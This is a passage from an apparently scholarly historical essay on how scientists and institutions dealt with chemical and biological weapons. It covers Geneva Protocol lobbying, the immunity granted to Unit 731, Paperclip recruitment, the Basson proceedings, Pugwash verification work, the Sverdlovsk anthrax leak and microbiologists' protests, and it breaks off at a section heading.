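At least 500 of the society's members had served in the wartime Chemical Warfare Service, whose future was in doubt after the war. The society lobbied every senator, arguing that gas was effective, that it was more humane than the alternatives, and that, judging by history, nations would use any effective weapon they had. Edgar Fahs Smith, the chemist who had chaired the expert subcommittee at Washington, argued against the Protocol to President Calvin Coolidge. Secretary of State Frank Kellogg met the society's representatives in November 1926 but couldn't get a compromise. In the Senate debate that December, Joseph Ransdell of Louisiana spoke for the society and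 hoped to see the Protocol "buried so deep it would never appear before us again". The State Department withdrew it, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

By then the gas lobby had changed its story. Officers of the Chemical Warfare Service who had once warned of catastrophe were now reassuring the newspapers. The president of the American Chemical Society blamed public feeling against gas on hysteria and propaganda. Price called the irony of that remark unsurpassed.

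Like the chemists, the American Legion and other veterans' organisations opposed the Protocol. Coolidge's administration let almost eighteen months pass between signing it and the Senate debate, which gave opponents time to organise. It also failed to use the support it had in the War Department and the Navy. We can't know whether the society would have won against a better-run campaign.

### The Red Cross and the women's league

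In February 1918 the International Committee of the Red Cross condemned poison gas as barbarous and criminal and appealed to the warring governments to stop using it. The governments blamed one another and kept using it. But the appeal came from an organisation that every army dealt with, and it condemned gas no matter who used it, whereas wartime propaganda had condemned only the enemy's use.

The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which grew out of a women's congress in 1915, opposed all war but singled out chemical warfare from the start. One of its representatives, Harriet Connor Brown, testified on disarmament to a U.S. House committee in January 1921. The league held its 1924 congress in Washington and set up a committee against scientific warfare. It saw its job largely as telling the public what gas would do to them.

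Some of the people warning against poison gas were chemists. Gertrud Woker, a Swiss biochemist, wrote the league's pamphlet *The Next War, a War of Poison Gas*. Her book on the subject went through six editions, and Nazi students later burned copies of it. Naima Sahlbom, a Swedish chemist, worked with the league's national sections. By 1929 the league also had a declaration by the French physicist Paul Langevin for "scientific men and women" to sign. The American Chemical Society would not warn against gas, but these scientists did so through a women's peace organisation.

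The league's achievements are hard to measure, partly because the league stressed its leading role in its own records. The Chemical Warfare Service seems to have taken the women's peace movement seriously. In 1923 a librarian there drew up a chart linking women's organisations, including the league, to international socialism. Hughes could also point to an opinion poll in favour of a ban when he overrode his experts. But in 1926 public disapproval of gas was not strong enough to defeat the chemists and veterans in the Senate.

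### Which theory fits?

Haas's theory fits the early taboo badly. Chemists had the expertise, but the quarrel between Haber and Staudinger shows that they didn't share the values or the policy aim that an epistemic community needs. The closest thing to a united group of experts was the Washington subcommittee, which opposed the taboo. It was unanimous, and its chairman was still pressing its case four years later. But the American gas lobby also fails Haas's test. It behaved like an interest group with technical knowledge, changing its claims about the danger of gas as its political needs changed.

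Finnemore and Sikkink's theory fits better. The Red Cross and the women's league were norm entrepreneurs of the kind they describe, and Hughes was the sort of ally in government whom campaigners need. But the theory can't explain everything, because the ban of 1899 came before any large campaign against gas, and some of the most effective publicity against gas came from people who wanted more gas weapons. Price better explains the norm's origins, while Finnemore and Sikkink's three stages help explain what happened once the Protocol existed.

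By the 1980s governments had come much closer to internalising the norm against poison gas. In 1926 Senator David Reed could argue openly that gassing an enemy was more merciful than blowing him up. Price and Tannenwald point out that neither Italy, which used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, nor Iraq, which used it against Iran in the 1980s, tried that defence. Iraq didn't admit to using gas until the last year of the war. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price suggested that even governments that used such weapons and refused to admit it had strengthened the idea that using them was aberrant.

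That did little to help the Ethiopians and Iranians. The norm had always protected some people better than others. The declaration of 1899 applied only between states that had signed it, and the Italians argued that Ethiopia did not deserve to be counted as a civilised nation.

The early norm also placed little restraint on chemists, because it applied only to the use of gas in war. In most countries, a chemist who developed new gases for the army in the 1920s and 1930s broke no law and had little reason to fear colleagues' disapproval.

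## Were scientists who built these weapons ever punished?

Stigma restrains people only if somebody punishes them for what they did, and hardly anyone punished Fritz Haber. After the Second World War, the victors had a better opportunity to punish scientists because they had prisoners, evidence and courts. American judges at Nuremberg gave German doctors who had experimented on prisoners sentences ranging from ten years in prison to death. The scientists who had developed germ weapons and nerve agents mostly fared much better.

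### Immunity for Unit 731

Unit 731 was a secret unit of the Japanese army, based near Harbin in occupied Manchuria and led by an army doctor, Ishii Shiro. From 1936 to 1945 it developed germ weapons and tested them on prisoners, killing roughly 500 to 600 a year. Johnson (2021), in *A Scientific Method to the Madness of Unit 731's Human Experimentation*, writes that its researchers called the prisoners "logs". When they published results in medical journals, they wrote that the subjects were monkeys, probably because they knew other scientists would disapprove.

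The unit burned almost all its records as the war ended, so anyone who wanted its results had to get them from its staff. Camp Detrick, the American army's germ weapons laboratory in Maryland, sent four investigators in turn. Murray Sanders went in the autumn of 1945 and Arvo Thompson early in 1946. The Japanese scientists told them that the work had been defensive and denied experimenting on people. Ishii claimed that he had only thought up problems and assigned experts to them, and so didn't know the details of the experiments.

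In January 1947 the Soviet Union, which had captured some of the unit's members, asked to question Ishii. Norbert Fell, an investigator from Camp Detrick, arrived that April. The Americans assured the Japanese scientists that they would use the information for science, not to prosecute anyone, and told Ishii to give the Soviets nothing of value. The scientists then began to talk. Nineteen doctors wrote a report on the human experiments, and others described how they had tried to spread disease in China. The last investigator, Edwin Hill, went later that year and reported that the new evidence had "greatly supplemented and amplified" what was known. He remarked that American laboratories could not have obtained such results because of scruples about experimenting on people.

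The Americans also paid for the research. In two memoranda from July 1947, Charles Willoughby, the head of intelligence for the American occupation, listed cash, food, gifts, entertainment and hotel bills worth 150,000 to 200,000 yen in all. He called this "a mere pittance" for "the fruit of 20 years’ laboratory tests and research". The historian Tsuneishi Keiichi found the memoranda in 2005, and *The United States and the Japanese Mengele* (Reed, 2006) quotes them at length.

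In August 1947 a committee of officials in Washington advised that the data was far more important to national security than prosecutions. The State Department was uneasy about promising immunity in writing, because the promise might later embarrass the United States. The Allied tribunal in Tokyo, which tried Japan's wartime leaders, never heard the evidence. Its Dutch judge, B. V. A. Röling, complained in 1981 that the American government had kept it secret from the court.

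The occupation authorities did prosecute doctors in a case where the victims were American and the defendants had no weapons data to offer. In 1948 an American military court in Yokohama convicted 23 people over fatal operations on captured airmen at Kyushu Imperial University. It sentenced five of them to death, but none were executed.

Only the Soviet Union put members of Unit 731 on trial. At Khabarovsk in December 1949, a military court sentenced twelve Japanese servicemen to between two and 25 years for making and using germ weapons. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation of Japan, dismissed the trial as communist propaganda, and Western newspapers largely ignored it. The Soviet Union was not a disinterested prosecutor, since it had its own germ weapons programme, but later evidence has confirmed much of the testimony. The surviving prisoners were back in Japan by the end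 of 1956. In 2018 Japan's national archives released the names of 3,607 members of the unit, very few of whom the Soviet court had tried.

The others went home, and some had successful careers. Naito Ryoichi, who had interpreted for Sanders, helped to found a blood bank that grew into Green Cross, a large drug company. Kitano Masaji, who had commanded the unit for part of the war, worked there too. Yoshimura Hisato, who had run its frostbite experiments, became president of a medical university in Kyoto. Ishii died at home in 1959. The American deal protected these men from prosecution, but it did not require Japanese universities and companies to employ them.

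### What the Americans got

Historians disagree about whether the data were any good. Fell called the human results "somewhat fragmentary", because no experiment had used enough people to give valid statistics. In *New Facts about US Payoff to Japan's Biological Warfare Unit 731*, Tsuneishi (2006) argues that Willoughby's intelligence section exaggerated the data's value because Washington was about to restrict the section's secret funds. He thinks the exaggeration was later accepted as fact. Of the three best-known reports, those on anthrax and glanders describe experiments on people, but the one on plague seems to describe a 1940 outbreak that Tsuneishi believes was natural.

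Sheldon Harris, who wrote a history of the unit, concluded that the data were of minor significance at best. He agreed with Sanders that the experiments were "crude" and "ineffective", though Sanders had left Japan before anyone admitted to the human experiments. Another historian, Till Bärnighausen, found that many of the experiments lacked rigour but made exceptions for those on mustard gas, freezing and tuberculosis.

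Johnson disagrees with both. He used testimony from Khabarovsk to show that the researchers formed hypotheses, compared treated prisoners with controls and changed their methods when something failed. When germ bombs worked badly, for example, the unit switched to dropping infected fleas from aircraft. It dropped them on Ningbo in 1940, and a Chinese medical article recorded 99 deaths from plague in 34 days. Johnson thinks the Americans wanted results from human subjects, information about how to spread disease and evidence from the field, and got all three.

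Johnson shows that the unit worked more methodically than the word "crude" implies. But methodical work can still produce unreliable results, and much of his evidence that the later attacks succeeded comes from Ishii's boasts and from defendants in a Soviet court. Johnson doesn't think good data would have justified the immunity. American officials gave up prosecuting the scientists because they expected the data to be valuable, and if Fell was right, they got rather little in return.

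### The chemists who made nerve agents

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, discovered the nerve agent tabun in 1936 while looking for insecticides. Two years later he and his colleagues found sarin, which is deadlier. They made its name from letters in their surnames and that of Otto Ambros, who became a company director. Ambros oversaw the factory at Dyhernfurth in Silesia that produced about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, partly with the labour of concentration camp prisoners. Germany never used nerve agents in battle.

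In 1948 American judges at Nuremberg convicted Ambros over forced labour at the company's Auschwitz plant and sentenced him to eight years in prison. Nobody went to prison for inventing or manufacturing nerve agents, which is unsurprising because the Geneva Protocol forbade only their use. Ambros was free by 1951 and became an adviser to chemical companies in Germany and the United States. Allied officers questioned Schrader at length, and he then went back to developing insecticides.

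Richard Kuhn, a Nobel laureate, discovered a third nerve agent, soman, in 1944. After the war he became president of the German Chemical Society, which later named a medal after him. The society stopped awarding it in 2005, nearly forty years after he died, because of his conduct under the Nazis.

The three main victors all wanted what these men knew. Britain relied largely on interrogations and on captured tabun bombs, which it studied at Porton Down, its chemical weapons laboratory. The Soviet Union captured the Dyhernfurth factory, shipped equipment home and put some German chemists to work. The United States brought chemists such as Friedrich Hoffmann to Edgewood Arsenal, the army's chemical weapons centre in Maryland. It also approached Kurt Blome, who had led German research on germ weapons. Judges at Nuremberg acquitted him in August 1947 of taking part in criminal experiments, and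 within months visitors from Camp Detrick were asking him about germ warfare.

### Using scientists and keeping them from a rival

Many of the Germans who went to the United States did so under Operation Paperclip, a military recruitment programme. The programme aimed to use the scientists' skills and to deny those skills to the Soviet Union, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Post-World War II Recruitment of German Scientists* (1995), a staff memorandum for an American government inquiry. Paperclip and its successors had brought over at least 1,600 scientists and dependants by the early 1970s.

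American policy was to exclude "ardent Nazis", but in March 1948 Captain Bosquet Wev, the naval officer who ran the agency in charge, told the State Department that to keep worrying about Nazi affiliations was "beating a dead Nazi horse" when communism was the far greater threat. A month later he warned that delays could let the Russians get the scientists. That September he signed the security certificate for Hubertus Strughold, a doctor who had directed the German air force's institute for aviation medicine. According to a 1947 intelligence report, Strughold's successful career under Hitler suggested full agreement with Nazism, though colleagues called him indifferent to politics or opposed to the Nazis.

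The two aims call for different treatment of a scientist. If the Americans had only wanted to keep someone away from the Soviets, they could have imprisoned him or let him live in the United States without doing weapons work. General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, suggested something close to the second option in a November 1946 memorandum about Otto Hahn. He had no objection to carefully screened foreign physicists settling in the country as citizens, but he strongly recommended keeping them away from the atomic programme, for reasons of security rather than ethics.

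Other parts of the armed forces plainly wanted the skills. In 1951 the head of the air force's School of Aviation Medicine asked for more "first-class scientists" from Germany and said he had been weeding out the weaker ones. He would have worried less about quality if his only aim had been to keep scientists from the Soviets.

So the argument that the knowledge would otherwise have gone to a rival explains only some of what the Americans did. It is a version of the replaceability argument, made by a government instead of the chemist looking for a job. It had some basis, since the Soviet Union was recruiting Germans and did ask for Ishii. The officials in Washington also had a point about trials, because a Soviet judge sat on the Tokyo tribunal and evidence about Unit 731 would have reached Moscow.

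But the Soviets already had some of the data. In 1946 their prosecutor had given the Americans evidence about the unit, obtained from prisoners the Soviets held. The Americans could also have tried Ishii for killing prisoners without presenting every technical detail, perhaps partly in closed session. He might then have refused to talk, leaving the United States without his data. That would have been a real loss, but it is a separate concern from keeping the data from Moscow.

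### Wouter Basson and the medical council

South Africa has tried to punish one weapons scientist, the military doctor Wouter Basson, through his profession. In the 1980s he ran Project Coast, the apartheid government's chemical and biological warfare programme. Prosecutors later charged him with murder, attempted murder, fraud and drug offences. After a trial of more than three years, a court acquitted him of all charges in 2002, and the state's appeals led to no further prosecution, according to the law article *Twenty years an accused*. James (2026), in *How Mbeki’s NPA failed to hold Wouter Basson accountable*, blames the failure on legal mistakes, political caution and problems with the evidence.

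The Health Professions Council of South Africa, which registers doctors, had an easier case to prove. Its committee needed proof only on a balance of probabilities, rather than beyond reasonable doubt as in a criminal court. It could also use Basson's sworn testimony from his criminal trial. He didn't dispute the basic facts, so the argument was mostly about whether a doctor may do what he had done.

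On 18 December 2013 the committee found him guilty of unprofessional conduct on four charges, as its chairman set out in Hugo (2013), in *Dr Wouter Basson*. Basson had:

- coordinated the large-scale production of tear gases, the incapacitating agent BZ, and the drugs Mandrax and ecstasy;
- helped to fill mortar bombs with tear gas for use in Angola;
- supplied drugs for sedating people whom South African forces kidnapped abroad;
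- provided cyanide capsules so that soldiers could kill themselves.

Basson argued that he had followed orders and acted as a soldier, not as a doctor, and that "the target is not my patient". The committee replied that a doctor is responsible for his own actions whatever his orders, and that medical ethics are the same in war and in peace. A doctor who wants to use medical skills against those ethics as a soldier should first give up his registration. A profession needs this sort of rule if it is to refuse weapons work, because it removes the excuse of following orders.

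None of the four charges in the ruling concerned germs. The committee had already cleared Basson of three charges that were mainly about research, partly because ideas about research ethics had changed since the 1980s. The ruling might therefore have posed little threat to a scientist who had only designed weapons.

The committee never decided on a penalty. During the sentencing hearings, the prosecutor presented a petition to strike Basson off the medical register. The South African Medical Association supported it, and the committee's chairman, Jannie Hugo, was one of the association's 17,400 members. He would not explain his connection with the petition or distance himself from it. In March 2019, the judge in *Basson v Hugo and Others* ordered Hugo and his remaining colleague to step down because a reasonable person could fear that they were biased (Potterill, 2019).

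The council complained that almost any panel of doctors would now be disqualified. Potterill (2019) later rejected this in *Health Professions Council of South Africa v Basson*, finding that membership of the association was no obstacle and that Hugo could have solved the problem by saying that the petition hadn't swayed him. Still, the more widely doctors condemn a colleague, the harder it is to find doctors who look impartial, and any profession that judges its own members faces the same difficulty.

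The change of panel also voided the 2013 verdict. The health minister told parliament in 2021 that the proceeding would have to start again, according to the National Assembly's *Question No. 242* (2021). The council appointed a new committee in 2023, but in April 2025 Basson asked the High Court to stop the case permanently. Medical Brief's *After 25 years and R20m, ‘Dr Death’ seeks permanent stay order* (2025) reported that the council had by then spent more than 20 million rand on it. The court refused his request in early 2026 and left the case to the council, as Venter reported in *Gauteng High Court denies Dr Basson’s request to halt disciplinary proceedings*.

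The council can now proceed, but by early December 2026 it had announced no new verdict or penalty. Basson, who is in his seventies, was still seeing patients at two private hospitals in Cape Town in 2025, according to a member of parliament quoted in *Wouter Basson turns to court to halt HPCSA disciplinary proceedings* (Daniels, 2025). In September 2026 the Southern Africa Litigation Centre protested against a public event at which he was due to talk about Project Coast (*SALC condemns platforming of “Dr Death” and Project Coast abuses*, 2026).

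### What other scientists could learn from this

There is little direct evidence that impunity encouraged later scientists to build weapons. Few scientists outside Japan and the American programme could have drawn a lesson from Unit 731 before 1981, when the journalist John Powell published details of the experiments in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Basson and his surgeon general, Niel Knobel, testified that in the 1980s they hadn't known about the codes and conventions that applied to their work. If they were telling the truth, they probably weren't thinking about whether they would be punished either.

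The scientists at Camp Detrick knew that the US government had protected Ishii's staff and paid for their results. Japanese medical students had teachers who had worked for Ishii's unit. In both countries, anyone who knew the story could see that a scientist with valuable knowledge might escape punishment however he had obtained it. Worse, Ishii's data were valuable because most scientists would not have done the experiments.

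Immunity can be justified, because insiders may need protection before they will expose a programme. But the Americans gave Ishii immunity in exchange for information they wanted for their own weapons research. They kept that information secret, so the public learned nothing that could have shamed the unit's doctors. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission tried a better bargain in the 1990s, offering amnesty for political crimes to people who fully disclosed them. The offer appealed only to people who expected a court to convict them. Basson testified before the commission in 1998 but never applied for amnesty, and the court acquitted him in 2002.

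## What did the Pugwash scientists achieve?

Pugwash, an international association of scientists that began in 1957, invited some people who worked on weapons to its meetings because it wanted to influence their governments. It didn't try to shame people for doing such work. Its members spent decades working out how inspectors could check that states were obeying a ban on chemical and biological weapons.

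### Private meetings

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much larger than planned. Its fallout made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and one of them died. In July 1955, amid worldwide alarm about the new bombs, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell launched the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. It warned that nuclear war might end the human race and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Two years later, 22 people from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash.

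Later meetings followed the same pattern. The organisers chose whom to invite, and guests came as individuals, not as representatives of governments. Nobody could disclose who had said what without the speaker's consent. Participants could therefore try out an idea without committing their governments to it. Many of them also advised ministers, so a promising idea could reach government quickly. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, write that officials at first tended to see Pugwash as politically unreliable. During the 1960s and 1970s, governments on both sides came to value it as an unofficial channel.

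### The 1959 conference

Pugwash worked mainly on nuclear weapons, but in August 1959 it devoted a conference to chemical and biological ones. According to Perry Robinson, who later took part in this work for decades, this was the first time since the Cold War began that scientists from both sides who knew the relevant fields had met to discuss these weapons. The US Army's Chemical Corps was then running a publicity campaign to persuade Congress and the press that such weapons were effective and humane.

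The 26 participants agreed on two recommendations. The first was that every state should renounce the use of chemical and biological weapons by joining the Geneva Protocol and giving up any right it had reserved to retaliate in kind. The second was that governments should end official secrecy over research in microbiology, toxicology and related fields, because secret laboratories made other countries suspicious. The participants expected germs and chemicals to be far harder to inspect for than atomic weapons, so they hoped openness would partly take the place of inspection.

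Mikhail Dubinin, a Soviet chemist with long ties to his country's chemical warfare preparations, told the conference that about two milligrams of certain substances on the skin could kill a person. These were the V agents, the family of nerve agents that includes VX. Western governments still kept the agents' chemical identity secret, and the US Army didn't publish its own estimates of the lethal dose for about another 20 years. Dubinin may have had permission to reveal the figure. His disclosure didn't prevent an arms race, as the United States began large-scale production of V agents in 1961 and the Soviet Union did so in 1972.

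### Trial inspections

Some participants soon came to doubt the value of public statements. In 1961 several Americans, including Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, declined to endorse the statement their conference issued. Perry Robinson suspects that Pugwash's leaders concluded from this that eminent scientists would have substantial influence only on matters they had studied thoroughly.

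At the 1963 conference in Dubrovnik, a few scientists talked on the beach about germ weapons. One of them was Matthew Meselson, an American molecular biologist, who had just visited an agency that checked for biological weapons in Western Europe. Its inspectors toured laboratories and examined their production records and lines of research. The scientists proposed that a few Western, Eastern and neutral countries try similar inspections. In 1964 Pugwash set up a study group on biological warfare to plan the experiment. It had held seven meetings by 1969, with 64 people from 16 countries.

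Pugwash had little money, so the new Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which the Swedish parliament funded, took over the trial inspections in 1966. SIPRI ran them in several parts of Europe and also sponsored research on detecting germs quickly. While Britain was preparing the proposals that led to the BWC, SIPRI staff told British ministers what they had learned. They also sent draft chapters of a six-volume study to negotiators in Geneva, because many of the negotiators knew little about the weapons they were discussing.

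By February 1971 the governments negotiating the BWC were deciding to leave serious verification out of it. The trials had given them some evidence about how inspection might work, but they chose not to use it. Perry Robinson still gives Pugwash some credit for the treaty. In 1967 Kissinger attended a Pugwash workshop in Czechoslovakia, where Meselson introduced him to serious thinking about biological arms control. Kissinger later influenced President Richard Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons, though he had also heard about the subject elsewhere.

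### Factories and diplomats

Negotiations over chemical weapons lasted much longer, which gave the scientists more time to prepare. Between 1974 and 1992, a Pugwash study group on chemical weapons held 25 meetings that brought together 312 people from 38 countries.

One of its main problems was how to inspect an ordinary chemical factory. Inspectors need to see enough to be confident that a plant isn't making weapons, but its owners don't want them to learn trade secrets. Members of the group therefore made trial visits to plants in West Germany in 1977, the United States in 1978, Sweden in 1979, Switzerland in 1982 and East Germany in 1987. Shell and Bayer were among the companies that cooperated. Planning the visits taught managers what a treaty would require, before diplomats brought the industry into the official talks. The negotiators later copied the method and encouraged states to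 run their own trial inspections.

The group also arranged for laboratories to compare how well they could identify traces of chemical weapons in dirty, diluted samples. With SIPRI, it studied thiodiglycol, a textile-industry solvent that Iraq had also bought to make mustard gas. The researchers worked out how much of it the world normally made and used, to judge ways of detecting purchases for weapons. Perry Robinson says the study influenced the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals.

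As the official talks became more serious in the 1980s, diplomats and their technical advisers began to attend the workshops, where they could learn the chemistry and discuss disputed clauses without committing their governments. By the time negotiators agreed the CWC in 1992, members of national negotiating teams outnumbered the group's more traditional participants. Pugwash had most of its influence by preparing ideas early, testing them in factories and teaching the people who advised the negotiators.

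Pugwash never proposed that scientists' refusal to build weapons could replace inspection. Joseph Rotblat, who had quit the atomic bomb project, was its secretary-general until 1973, but its chemical weapons group worked on inspection rather than on persuading chemists to follow his example. That made sense in the Cold War, because a promise by Soviet chemists to refuse weapons work would have meant little to American officials if they couldn't check it.

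### How much credit do they deserve?

In the late 1960s, officials in the leading Western countries often mocked the idea of a treaty banning chemical weapons. Twenty years later they took it seriously, and Perry Robinson thinks Pugwash was partly responsible. He was an insider, though, and the confidentiality rules make it hard for anyone else to establish who persuaded whom. Kraft and her colleagues, independent historians, also find Pugwash's influence hard to assess. They think it arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have changed some policies directly. They see Pugwash as closer to an international campaigning organisation than to an epistemic community.

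The technical work is easier to judge than the conversations, because researchers can compare it with what negotiators did later. The trial inspections and the thiodiglycol study seem to have contributed to the CWC. But the earlier trials for biological weapons did not persuade governments to include inspections in the BWC, perhaps partly because biology is harder to inspect. Even so, Pugwash seems to have been able to help governments design inspections they already wanted, but not to persuade reluctant governments to accept them.

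Critics have also argued that Western scientists who campaigned for arms control unwittingly served Soviet foreign policy. People were supposed to come to Pugwash as individuals, but Communist governments sent official delegations. Vladimir Pavlichenko, the Soviet official who interpreted at the first meeting, attended the first 15 conferences. Other participants generally assumed that he worked for the KGB, the Soviet security service.

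This supervision did little harm to some of Pugwash's work. A delegate who reported to Moscow could carry a proposal there, and participants could test an inspection method in a factory no matter who had suggested it. But a Soviet scientist could hardly reveal a secret weapons programme with the KGB in the room, and might not have known about one anyway. In the Statecraft interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Meselson recalled that a Soviet diplomat once asked him for the coordinates of a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The diplomat had to report them under the BWC's information exchanges, but his own defence ministry wouldn't give them to him.

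### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, died of anthrax. American intelligence agencies came to believe that spores had escaped from the military laboratory, which would suggest that the Soviet Union was breaking the BWC. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

The CIA asked Meselson to help assess the evidence in 1980, and he thought the Soviet explanation was plausible. People had kept falling ill for about six weeks, but a cloud of spores would have passed quickly, and according to textbooks anthrax took only five to seven days to develop. Bad meat kept in refrigerators could explain the later cases.

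Meselson asked to visit Sverdlovsk, and in July 1986 his cousin Martin Kaplan, who was then running Pugwash, passed the request to a Soviet ambassador in Geneva. The Soviets invited Meselson to Moscow instead. Meselson (1986) recorded in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* that four doctors who had worked on the outbreak told him a 29-ton batch of contaminated animal feed had caused it. They gave him daily case numbers and copies of the public warnings about meat, and showed him autopsy photographs of damaged intestines.

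Two years later he helped to bring three Soviet health officials to the United States to present their case. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Meselson (1988) called their account "plausible and consistent" with what was known from earlier outbreaks. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg had also visited Moscow in 1986 and judged the Soviet account "very likely to be true", according to a 2021 New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald. The CIA was more suspicious, and thought the Soviets had probably timed Meselson's invitation to win a propaganda advantage at a BWC review conference that September.

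Meselson finally reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so his team used gravestones, pathologists' notes and a list of the dead that the government had compiled to compensate their families. Jeanne Guillemin, a medical anthropologist and Meselson's wife, directed interviews with relatives to find out where the victims had been in early April 1979.

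Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, mapped where 66 patients had been during the day. They placed 57 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Animals had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line. Five victims lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes inside it, which began on 2 April. Between then and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the line only on 2 April. The team concluded that a cloud of anthrax had escaped from the laboratory. The late cases no longer counted against this, because rediscovered studies from the 1950s indicated that inhaled anthrax could take weeks to cause symptoms.

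Some local scientists had known or suspected the truth since 1979. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher, told the New York Times that the pattern of cases had immediately ruled out food as the cause, but that he had no choice but to join the cover-up. Lev Grinberg, a pathologist, secretly preserved evidence from the outbreak. Their inside knowledge might have exposed a violation, but disclosing it was too dangerous.

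Meselson later said he had only been reporting what the Soviets told him, and should have made that clearer. This is partly fair, since he kept asking for a proper investigation. But he endorsed the Soviet account in his own words in 1988. According to Wampler and Blanton's *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001), he told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. After 1994 he and American intelligence analysts still disagreed about the size of the leak. He estimated that no more than a gram of spores had escaped, which could have come from lawful defensive research, while the analysts thought it must have been pounds.

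Through Pugwash, Meselson was able to question Soviet doctors, but the Soviet government chose the doctors and kept him away from the city. His friendly contacts probably made a false story more believable. He found the real cause only when he could do roughly what a treaty inspector would have done years earlier.

### Since 2011

Pugwash's chemical and biological weapons group held its 33rd workshop on the two treaties banning those weapons in December 2011 and then lapsed. It restarted in October 2025 with an online meeting of more than 75 people. Pugwash reported that Götz Neuneck, who chairs its council, told them the organisation had little money or staff and relied on trust among peers.

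In August 2026 the group attended a BWC meeting in Geneva, the first time in a decade that it had attended a meeting of either treaty. Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026) reports that the group handed out a briefing note calling for a stronger institution to support the treaty, a verification system and a way to review new science. Participants at the 2025 meeting had also suggested that countries volunteer to test verification methods under realistic conditions, much as the scientists on the beach at Dubrovnik had proposed in 1963. Member states will consider how to strengthen the treaty at a review conference in 2027.

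## Did microbiologists' protests end the American germ weapons programme?

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up germ weapons and destroy its stocks. Over the previous three years, thousands of American scientists had protested against chemical and biological weapons, and microbiologists had argued over whether their professional society should keep advising the army's germ warfare laboratory. If the protests brought about Nixon's decision, scientists helped make a government abandon a weapon it already had.

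### The society and the laboratory

Prominent microbiologists helped to plan and staff Camp Detrick, later renamed Fort Detrick, during the Second World War, and many kept ties with it afterwards. *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (Vogel, 2021), a history of the programme's scientists, reports that half of the presidents of the Society of American Bacteriologists (later the American Society for Microbiology) who served between 1930 and 1970 had some connection with germ weapons research during their careers. Riley Housewright, the society's president in 1966, was Detrick's scientific director at the time.

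In 1955 the society set up a committee to advise Detrick, modelled on the American Chemical Society's committee advising the army's chemists. Members needed security clearances, so a president of the society might appoint people to a committee whose work he wasn't allowed to know about. Presidents also consulted Detrick's technical director before filling a vacancy, according to the *Newsletter* (1967) of the American Society for Microbiology's Northern California branch. Members toured the laboratories and told the scientific director what they thought of the research. They met only once or twice a year, and Vogel thinks their technical help mattered less than the professional endorsement that came with it.

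These ties made it very hard for the society to stigmatise the work. Detrick employed so many microbiologists that, as one of them put it in 1952, the society would have to be "prepared to anathematize all of these people". Its leaders preferred not to discuss germ warfare in public.

### Theodor Rosebury

Theodor Rosebury of Columbia University was one microbiologist who did discuss it. In 1942 he and the immunologist Elvin Kabat wrote a report arguing that germ warfare was a serious possibility, especially with germs notorious for infecting laboratory workers. The report got them both recruited to the weapons programme. Rosebury directed research on airborne infection at Detrick and nearly died of psittacosis, or parrot fever, which he caught in the laboratory.

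After the war Rosebury wanted the public to know what germ weapons might do, but he couldn't legally reveal what he had learned at Detrick. So he and Kabat published a report they had written before they had access to any secrets. Army censors delayed it but concluded they couldn't stop it. When it appeared in 1947, a Harvard microbiologist lobbied to have both men fired. In 1949 Rosebury published a popular book, *Peace or Pestilence*, in which he took care to cite an open source for each specific claim.

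In 1950 a United Nations official hired Rosebury to list all the papers that germ warfare laboratories had published. The papers were already public, but the UN dropped the project after an unofficial warning that the list would be "both dangerous and misleading". Rosebury left Columbia within months, for reasons that remain unclear, and kept quiet about germ warfare for most of the 1950s.

Rosebury took up the subject again after attending the Pugwash conference of 1959, though he thought most of the other participants were amateurs. He also disagreed with the Pugwash approach of advising governments in private. He preferred to tell the public that the research was unethical, an argument that didn't depend on knowing the army's latest secrets. He still kept a large file of unclassified literature on germ warfare, which he used to help journalists such as Seymour Hersh.

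### Five thousand signatures

The Vietnam War gave critics of these weapons a much larger audience, because American forces were using herbicides and tear gas there. In 1966, 22 scientists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson to object. Matthew Meselson and John Edsall, a biochemist also at Harvard, then began collecting signatures for the letter. They posted only about 3,000 copies, mostly to members of the Federation of American Scientists, but more than 5,000 people with doctorates or medical degrees signed, according to the student newspaper the Harvard Crimson (Kramer, in *Scientists Consider, And Act On, Dangers of Biological Warfare*).

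Four scientists took the letter to the White House on 14 February 1967. Kramer's *Over 5000 Scientists Ask President To Ban Chemical-Biological Warfare* reports that the signatories included 17 Nobel laureates and 129 members of the National Academy of Sciences. They asked Johnson to stop using chemical weapons in Vietnam and to declare that the United States would not be the first to use biological ones. They neither asked him to close Detrick nor promised to refuse work there. They therefore gave up much less than some physicists would by signing the Star Wars pledge in the 1980s, and their letter didn't threaten the programme's supply of staff.

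Meselson's case against germ weapons was mostly practical. Commanders couldn't predict how far a disease would spread or how much resistance the victims would have. People could protect themselves with masks and shelters if warned, so the weapons would work best in a surprise attack. He also told Kramer that once a great power had paid to develop germ weapons, they would become cheap enough that a single madman could use them to destroy a city.

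### The revolt over the committee

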